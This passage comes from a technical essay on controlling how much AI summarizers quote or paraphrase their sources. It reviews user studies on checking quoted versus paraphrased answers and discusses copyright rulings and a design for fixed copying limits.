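A small comparison in *The Halt Vector* (2026) is more favourable to the penalty. It tested a uniform length penalty against budgets that a program derived for each problem from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. The penalty shortened reasoning by 5.9%, more than any of the budgets did, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.3%. The best budget shortened reasoning by 4.5% and reached 83.0% accuracy, but another shortened it by only 0.3% and scored 79.2%. Setting a separate target for each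 problem therefore does not guarantee a better result. These differences are small, and the program chose the budgets, as Ladhak and colleagues' selector chose the level of copying for each document.

### Where the analogy with length breaks down

Comparing length with copying is useful because in both cases the reward is biased, the right amount varies between requests, and a uniform penalty cannot separate the useful part from the rest. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about reasoning that predicts what a shopper will search for, where a long chain may be redundant or may contain a necessary inference.

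Measurement is the clearest difference. Once a developer has chosen words or tokens as the unit, a program can count length exactly, and a text with many fewer words will almost always have fewer tokens too. Measures of copying can disagree about whether anything has changed. In the speeches that Tulu wrote, unconditional ParaPO training reduced the share of 11-word sequences found in the Pile from 16.8% to 10.6%, but the share of 5-word sequences stayed at 98.4%. By one measure the training worked, and by the other it did nothing. (Most 5-word sequences occur somewhere in a collection that large, so the shorter measure would tell a developer more about a single source document.)

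A model can meet an exact length without writing anything useful. The RecGPT report warns that a model rewarded for reaching a set number of tokens can fill the space with repetition. Setting a maximum length instead removes that incentive. Still, a padded 150-word answer does have 150 words, and a reader can see the padding. By contrast, the "but" insertions in Chan and colleagues' summaries lowered the measured density while leaving the copied words in place, so the density measurement was misleading.

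L1 also had an advantage that no summarizer has, because its accuracy reward compared the final answer with a known solution, regardless of length. A summarizer's developer usually has to rely on an automatic checker, which favours copied text. Pham and colleagues report that checkers also accept a sentence in the model's own words more often the closer it stays to a passage. If a developer combined such a checker with a target for low copying, the model could raise both parts of the reward by writing near-copies that exact matching misses, a loophole with no equivalent in length control.

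Training pairs are also harder to obtain for copying than for length. Yuan and colleagues only had to count the words in an existing collection, because any two answers of different lengths will do. For copying, a developer needs two accurate versions of the same content with different amounts of borrowed wording. Chen and colleagues had a larger model write the second version, but a developer of summarizers would also have to check each new version against its source.

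Models still do not reliably follow numeric targets, even for length. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that most models could follow moderate length targets but missed very short and very long ones, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently reached 8,192 words.

Finally, users know more about the length they want than about how much copying they want. A form has a word limit, a phone has a small screen, and most people can picture a page. But users may know only whether they need the exact words, so a setting with two values, like the one in ParaPO, is one they can choose. That setting applies to the whole output, however. A tenant who wants the notice clause of a lease word for word and everything else in plain language cannot request this with "Yes" or "No", or with any single copy rate.

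## What readers gain and lose between quotation and paraphrase

To choose well between quotation and paraphrase, readers need to know what they gain and lose with each. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) measured these trade-offs for answers to search queries. People rated how useful the answers were and were timed as they checked each sentence against its sources.

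### Five versions of one answer

The study defines five points by how an answer's meaning relates to that of its sources. The example below addresses whether parents can give cough and cold medicines to children under four. It comes from the sample answers the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate, not from the answers people rated.

| Point | What the answer may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | List passages from the sources | A passage that recommends fluids and a humidifier before it reaches the warning |
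| Quoted | Join exact quotations with a few other words | "These medicines should not be given to children under 4 years of age" |
| Paraphrased | Reword the quotations, keeping all their information and adding none | "children under 4 years of age should not take OTC cold and cough medicines" |
| Entailed | Also leave information out and draw conclusions | Regulators and drug makers "advise against giving cough and cold medicines to children under 4" |
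| Abstractive | Also add claims that the sources lack | The same advice, plus a warning about aspirin and Reye's syndrome |

The quoted and paraphrased answers also tell parents to talk to a paediatrician first, which the entailed answer leaves out.

These points are not levels of extractiveness, since even the paraphrased example shares the run "children under 4 years of age" with its source. The quoted answers in the experiment do copy heavily. Quotations make up 82% of their words and average 14.5 words each, which implies a density of at least about 12 (0.82 × 14.5), close to the 11.7 of HydraSum's high-copying decoder.

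### What the raters found

GPT-4 wrote each quoted answer from passages of about 1,000 characters, then rewrote that answer to produce the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. Worledge and colleagues also tested two systems that find at least some of their citations after writing the answer: GPT-4 combined with Google's Vertex citation tool, and Google Gemini as it worked in August and September 2024.

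The 480 queries were real Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several sources, and medical questions. The raters were 31 crowd workers in the United States who had passed a screening test. No rater checked citations for the same query at two different points, because familiarity with the sources would have made the second check faster.

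In the table, a citation is correct if it supports at least one claim in its sentence, and a sentence is fully supported if it has citations for all its claims. Most of the percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Version | Words per answer | Correct citations | Fully supported sentences | Cited but not fully supported | Time to check a sentence (quoted = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
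| Quoted | 57 | 99% | 90% | 3% | 1 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 95–100% | 89% | 8% | just over 1.4 |
| Entailed | 33 | 96% | 85% | 12% | 1.4 to 3 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 95–100% | 76% | 14% | 1.4 to 3 |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 79% | 43% | 18% | about 3 |
| Gemini | 48 | 83% | 17% | 13% | longer than for the four versions above |

The paper's headline figure for Gemini is 15.0% fully supported, apparently because that figure excludes sentences that need no citation. The extractive answers average 236 words and are passages taken from the sources, so they are supported by definition.

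The share of fully supported sentences falls only from 90% in the quoted version to 85% in the entailed version, but the share with a citation that doesn't fully support them rises from 3% to 12%. About two thirds of the unsupported sentences in quoted answers have no citation, which a reader can easily see, whereas a sentence whose citation supports most of its claims looks the same as a fully supported one.

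Perceived usefulness rose from extractive to quoted answers, rose again with paraphrasing, and rose more strongly with the entailed version. The paper reports an increase of "as much as 200%" across the whole range. On a scale from 1 to 3, an increase that large is possible only if every extractive answer scored 1 and every answer at the other end scored 3, so the researchers may have rescaled the ratings or meant that the score doubled.

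Much of the gain must come before any rewording. In the sample examined, about 74% of quoted answers already had the top rating, so their average was between 2.5 and 2.7 out of 3. Quoted answers are more useful than extractive ones mainly because they leave out irrelevant text.

The complaints about the remaining quoted answers depended on the kind of query:

| Query | Quoted answers below the top rating | Most common complaints |
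|---|---|---|
| Google search | 31% | Too long (38% of these answers) |
| Explain to a third-grader | 28% | Unsuitable style (72%) |
| Several facts combined | 26% | Too long (63%), no conclusion (53%) |
| Medical question | 19% | Too long (80%) |

Rewording can fix an unsuitable style, but it does not shorten an answer or supply a missing conclusion. On medical questions and questions that combine several facts, the paraphrased answers were no more useful than the quoted ones and took longer to check. So a reader who asks for less copying may actually want a shorter or more direct answer, which controlling the level of copying alone would not provide.

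### Why a quotation is quicker to check

A program can check a quotation by searching the source for the exact text. If it finds a match, the reader only has to decide whether the passage means the same thing in its original context.

A reader can't check a paraphrase by searching the source for its exact words. They have to find the right passage, understand both texts and compare their meanings, for example by deciding whether "advise against giving" is as strong as "should not be given". An entailed sentence may also depend on several passages. Cited sentences averaged 1.9 citations in the entailed answers and 1.2 in the quoted ones.

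Unsupported sentences took longer to check, but they do not explain the difference between the versions, because checking time also rose with abstraction among sentences fully supported by their citations.

The raters knew from their guidelines that they could trust every quotation to be word for word. Readers without that assurance would have to check quotations against the source, and so would lose some of the advantage of quotation. A developer should therefore run the string match and show readers which quotations passed.

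String matching cannot detect a quotation taken out of context. One answer about India's constitution quoted a statement about property rights that was only an option in a multiple-choice question. In another example, a quotation beginning "These uses" followed a sentence about how manufacturers isolate lithium, so the phrase referred to the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues found the same fault in extractive summaries. After excluding raters' mistakes, Worledge and colleagues counted 3 such errors among 1,383 citations in quoted answers. They counted 23 citation errors among 998 in entailed answers, mostly because the answer was more specific than its source.

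Entailed answers were shorter than quoted ones, but each sentence took longer to check, so checking a whole answer took about as long or longer. Paraphrased answers were as long as the quoted answers and slower to check.

### How the cost of an error changes the choice

An entailed answer is about 24 words shorter than a quoted one, which saves six seconds at 240 words a minute. It also contains about 0.1 more sentences that their citations do not fully support (92 compared with 43, over roughly 480 answers). By this rough calculation, a reader who checks nothing should prefer the quoted version if each such sentence wastes more than about a minute of their time on average.

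An unsupported sentence may still be true, and the calculation assigns no value to a direct conclusion. But a tenant who misses the notice period in a lease can lose far more than the minute or less that a wrong answer in a trivia game probably wastes.

Worledge and colleagues similarly suggest extractive or quoted answers for lawyers searching case documents and abstractive ones for brainstorming. The hardest cases arise when an error would be serious but the reader cannot use the original wording, as when a patient reads medical records. For these, they recommend paraphrased or entailed answers, with an expert to check them.

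They also suggest that a system could choose how much to quote for each query, let users decide, or quote the important claims and reword the rest. The last option would suit the tenant who needs only the notice clause word for word, but either the system would have to judge which clause matters or the tenant would have to mark it.

### Would readers choose well?

Readers have some sense of when sources matter. In a survey of 200 people, also by Worledge and colleagues, those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions and chatbots for lower-stakes tasks that required a lot of research. Similarly, participants in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) who valued speed leaned towards an AI-written summary of the search results, while those who wanted to check the sources tended to find it redundant or risky.

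But it is hard to recognise which queries need checking. Participants in *VizCopilot* (2025), a study of a workplace chatbot, were less likely to check an answer when their question seemed simple, and they often misjudged this. A reader who makes the same mistake would also choose too little quotation.

Readers may also prefer answers that are hard to check. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four search engines that write their own answers and found that citations tended to be less accurate where perceived usefulness was higher. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers, 70% of them correct, with one of three kinds of support: only the original PDF, an automatic tool called TopK, or supporting information written by a language model. They trusted the AI most when a language model wrote the support, and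 those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers.

Many readers do not check sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and engaged even less with those of the other systems. Satisfaction remained high even for systems with less accurate references. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a tool for literature reviews and found that 22 of 63 participants gave high trust ratings to its summaries and reports without further human checking, after using it only briefly. Quotations that are quick to check have little benefit for such readers unless a program does the checking.

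Two studies asked people to choose between versions of a text, but neither varied the amount of copying. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, 195 of 275 people preferred an AI summary of a medical consultation to a clinician's. They saw only one pair of summaries, so the result may reflect those two texts. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of readers preferred a research abstract edited by a language model to the human-written and fully generated versions. Among readers who knew how each version had been produced, 55% chose the edited one, while those who had to guess showed no significant preference. The label on a copying control could also influence readers, so a developer should test the labels as well as the summaries.

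None of these studies let readers set the amount of copying and then measured whether their choice helped them. Such a study could give people a task with a known right answer, such as finding the notice period in a lease, and record their setting, accuracy and completion time. Until that evidence exists, developers should be cautious about using satisfaction ratings to choose the default, because the ratings could favour the summaries that are hardest to check.

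### From answers to summaries

The findings about checking time should carry over best to summaries of a single document, because they depend on how people compare texts. The advantage of quotations could be larger there, because the raters saw each cited passage highlighted in a short excerpt, while the reader of a summary may have to find it in a 40-page contract. Searching for quoted words finds the right clause immediately, but searching for a paraphrase may find nothing.

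The gains in usefulness probably carry over less well, because some came from combining several web pages or answering a question directly, and a general summary may do neither. The support rates depend on the model as well as the task, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the rates are consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that summaries were less faithful when users requested less copying.

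A summary can also mislead by omission. If a lease requires sixty days' notice but makes an exception for tenants who move for work, a summary that quotes only the notice requirement passes every string-matching check. A reader who checked each sentence would find nothing wrong and still not know about the exception.

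## Copyright limits that a user cannot set aside

A user who asks for a lot of quotation may harm the publisher, whereas too little quotation mostly harms only the user. If a summary reproduces enough of a newspaper article, the reader no longer needs to visit the newspaper's site or pay for a subscription, and the publisher loses income because of a setting it had no say in. Conditioning on a target can make this worse, because a well-trained model will reproduce the whole article for a user who wants it. The publisher's interest is therefore a reason for a fixed limit that no user can change.

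Song and colleagues write that EU standards treat 11 or more consecutive words as the author's intellectual creation, which copyright protects, and they credit the claim to a 2019 paper by de Castilho and colleagues. The number evidently goes back to the European Court of Justice's *Infopaq v DDF* (2009), but that judgment sets no such threshold. It therefore gives no assurance that stopping every copied run at ten words would keep a summarizer within the law.

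### Where the eleven words came from

Infopaq was a media-monitoring company that sent its customers summaries of articles from Danish newspapers. To find the right articles, its staff scanned the papers, and software converted the pages to text and searched for chosen words. For each match, the software saved an eleven-word extract, consisting of the search word and the five words on either side, and recorded how far into the text the match occurred. It then deleted the full text and printed a cover sheet with the extracts. The Danish newspaper publishers' association objected that Infopaq needed permission.

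The European Court of Justice held that copyright does not protect single words, but that an author can be original in choosing, ordering and combining them. Even part of a sentence may show that originality. Storing and printing an eleven-word extract is therefore a partial reproduction if the extract expresses the author's own intellectual creation, and national courts must decide whether it does.

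So eleven was a setting in Infopaq's software. Protection depends on originality, so a shorter run of words can be protected while a longer, routine one is not. Limiting copied runs to ten words therefore lowers the risk of copying protected wording but does not remove it. Word counts also vary between languages. The software saved only eleven Danish words in one printed extract, about the sale of the telecommunications group TDC, but the extract has 14 words in the judgment's English version.

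The court also warned that many short extracts can add up to long fragments. If a search word occurs twice, eleven words apart, the two extracts join into 22 consecutive words, even if each extract is within a length limit.

The case then returned to Denmark, where the Supreme Court found that the process occasionally captured protected text, according to Wolters Kluwer's report *Denmark*. Because a printout is not a temporary copy, Infopaq needed the publishers' consent, even though it kept every extract to eleven words. The summaries themselves were not in dispute, since both sides accepted that writing a genuinely independent summary is lawful.

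### The press publishers' right

The EU's 2019 copyright directive added a right that does not depend on originality. Article 15 gives press publishers in the EU control over how online services use their publications, for about two years after publication. It does not cover hyperlinks, private or non-commercial use by individual readers, or "individual words or very short extracts". The directive sets no word limit for a very short extract.

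A news summarizer can need permission to copy even a sentence too routine to count as anyone's intellectual creation. The private-use exception covers the reader, not the company that supplies the summary, so a reader who chooses "high copying" cannot give the company permission to copy.

### US rulings on summaries

In the United States, a copyright owner must show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected parts. Copyright does not protect facts, but it can protect a journalist's wording. Three 2025 rulings applied this test to summaries written by language models.

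In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York dismissed a claim against OpenAI by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had produced detailed summaries of its articles, usually as bullet points. Stein found that the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and held that they did not infringe as a matter of law.

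In October, Stein reached the opposite result for novels. He refused to dismiss a group of authors' claim over ChatGPT's outputs, according to *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), a case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The outputs included a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. Stein wrote that a reasonable jury could find both substantially similar to the novel because they used its setting, plot and characters.

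Summarizing a novel differs from summarizing news because a novelist invents the events, while a journalist reports them. A plot summary might infringe copyright without sharing a phrase with the book, so a low copy rate does not make it lawful. Copy rate, coverage, density and MINT all compare wording, so they would not detect this kind of infringement.

In November, Judge McMahon (2025) let news publishers proceed with a claim over what they called "substitutive summaries" (*Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*). The Atlantic, the Guardian, Vox Media and others had sued Cohere, a Canadian company whose Command models retrieve articles to answer questions. Cohere argued that Command put unprotected facts into new sentences and copied very little. The publishers submitted 75 examples, saying that 50 included verbatim copies and the other 25 mixed copying with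 close paraphrase. In one example, a question about undecided voters allegedly returned eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article almost unchanged.

This ruling does not settle whether a fully reworded news summary infringes when it replaces the article. *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a commentary on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, suggests that Cohere's argument may have been only about outputs without copied passages, but that McMahon did not read it that way. Stein's April ruling, which OpenAI won, is the only one of the three that dealt with reworded news.

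Cohere also cited an appeals court's 1999 ruling, *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline*, as showing that copying about 20% of an article is generally acceptable and copying well over half usually is not. McMahon replied that the court had rejected any "simple word count" in the same ruling. These percentages are also shares of the article, while the copy rate is a share of the summary. A 100-word summary copied entirely from a 5,000-word article has a copy rate of 100% but takes 2% of the article. An 800-word summary of a 1,000-word article can have a single-word copy rate of 50% and still take 40% of the article.

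The October and November rulings only allow the claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Stein expressly left open whether the outputs might be fair use, the US exception for some unlicensed copying. One factor in fair use is the effect on the market for the original, so whether the outputs replace the original could matter more for fair use than in the test for similarity.

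The October ruling is narrower than its critics suggest. They think it already goes too far, and Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* relays the legal scholar Matthew Sag's warning that it could make much of Wikipedia infringing. But Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion to dismiss claim* (2025) quotes Stein's remark that most of the other outputs were much less detailed than the two he discussed, and he did not rule on those.

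The main questions were still open in early November 2026. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the New York court in September to rule that training is fair use, and that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors does not cover what its models write. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that publishers with 10.8 million works at stake are still waiting for a decision. The publishers also object to AI using their work to answer users' questions, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026). The foundation takes neither side but asks the court to protect content that AI can replace.

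### What a fixed limit costs the reader

Infopaq's software is a real example of a fixed extract length, although it was meant to help people find articles, not to satisfy copyright law. A reader of the TDC extract learns that a sale is coming and that somebody is expected to buy the company, but the extract ends before any buyer or price. Anyone who needed the exact wording had to go back to the newspaper, and the cover sheet gave the page and the position of the match, 73% of the way through the text.

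A language model under a similar limit can do more damage because it can hide the omission. Suppose a lease says "The tenant shall give sixty days' written notice unless the tenant is moving for work". A ten-word ceiling ends the quotation after "unless the", and a model that tidied the ending would drop the exception. The quotations in Worledge and colleagues' answers averaged 14.5 words, so a ten-word ceiling would cut many of them short.

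The model could also stay under the ceiling by changing a word in the middle of a quotation, as Dreyer and colleagues' decoding penalty encourages. It is safer to let the model quote in full and have a separate program enforce the ceiling afterwards by visibly cutting the quotation and linking to the passage.

Less copying does not always benefit publishers either. In the Cohere case, they also complained that Command invented articles under their names when its retrieval feature was off, and McMahon let those trademark claims proceed too. A limit on copying would still harm publishers if it replaced accurate quotations with inaccurate paraphrases.

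### A ceiling with a free range below it

A system can combine a fixed limit with a user's setting by treating them differently. The user's setting is a target, which the system tries to match, and the limit is a condition that every summary has to meet. For each source, the developer sets M, the longest copied run allowed, and T, the most words of that source that one user may see in total. The system then solves

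Choose the summary with the best quality and the closest match to the requested level, subject to: longest copied run ≤ M, and source words shown so far ≤ T

T is necessary because of the problem the court saw in Infopaq's process. Without T, a user could collect a 1,000-word article in 100 requests for ten words each.

The ceiling M leaves much of the scale free. If no run is longer than M, then |f|² is at most M × |f| for every fragment. Adding up the fragments and dividing by the length of the summary gives

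Density ≤ M × coverage

With M = 10, a reader can still ask for a summary that takes every word from the source in runs of up to ten words, as long as it stays within T. The reader can also choose Chan and colleagues' high-copying range, which starts at a density of 3.3. But the ceiling keeps density at 10 or below, so the reader cannot get long quotations or summaries that quote as heavily as Worledge and colleagues' quoted answers.

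The program should treat two copied runs as one when they follow the same order in the source and only a word or two has changed between them. With exact matching alone, Dreyer and colleagues' near-copy about the supreme court would easily pass a ten-word ceiling, because its copy rates imply that its longest unbroken run is only five words. Joining the runs makes the near-copy count as a single long run, so it fails, and also catches copying interrupted by an inserted "but".

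The following settings illustrate the design. The numbers are invented and have no legal standing.

| Source | Longest run (M) | Total shown (T) | User's setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own text, or public domain | no limit | no limit | full range |
| Licensed text | set by the licence | set by the licence | free within the licence |
| Protected news article | 10 words | 50 words | free below the limits |
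| Protected novel | 10 words | 50 words | free below the limits, with a cap on plot detail |
| Unknown | 10 words | 50 words | free below the limits |

The cap on plot detail is the hardest part to build. Stein's October ruling suggests that detail matters, but provides no way to measure it. A maximum length for plot summaries would be crude but easy to enforce.

When a request exceeds a limit, the system should say so and point to the original passage.

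### What the system must know about the source

To choose the right row of the table, the system needs information on whether copyright still protects the text, who owns the copyright, whether the company has a licence, and whether the content is fact or fiction. A work's age alone doesn't show whether the text is protected, because a recent translation of an old book can have its own copyright. For news in the EU, the system also needs the publication date, because the press publishers' right expires.

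A single page can contain both public-domain and copyrighted text. US court opinions are in the public domain, but the legal database Westlaw adds its own short summaries of the points of law, called headnotes. The Rio Times reports that a federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the headnotes at issue were original enough for copyright. A summarizer for lawyers would have to apply the copying limits to the headnotes but not to the opinion.

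Websites provide little of this information in machine-readable form. Many publish instructions on which pages crawlers should avoid, and the publishers in the Cohere case said they had done so. These instructions can show that an owner objects to collection, but they don't specify how much a summary may quote, and their absence is not permission.

A developer can always determine whether the system retrieved a text or the user supplied it. A long quotation from a paywalled article that the system retrieved can replace a subscription, but quoting an article the user pasted in replaces much less, because the user already has it. A developer who cannot determine the copyright status of every document could therefore apply the strict limits to retrieved text and relax them for text the user supplies. The tenant would then get the notice clause in full, despite not having written the lease and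 being unable to call it "own text". This rule follows the harm to the publisher more closely than the law, which may still treat a pasted article as protected, especially if the user publishes the summary.
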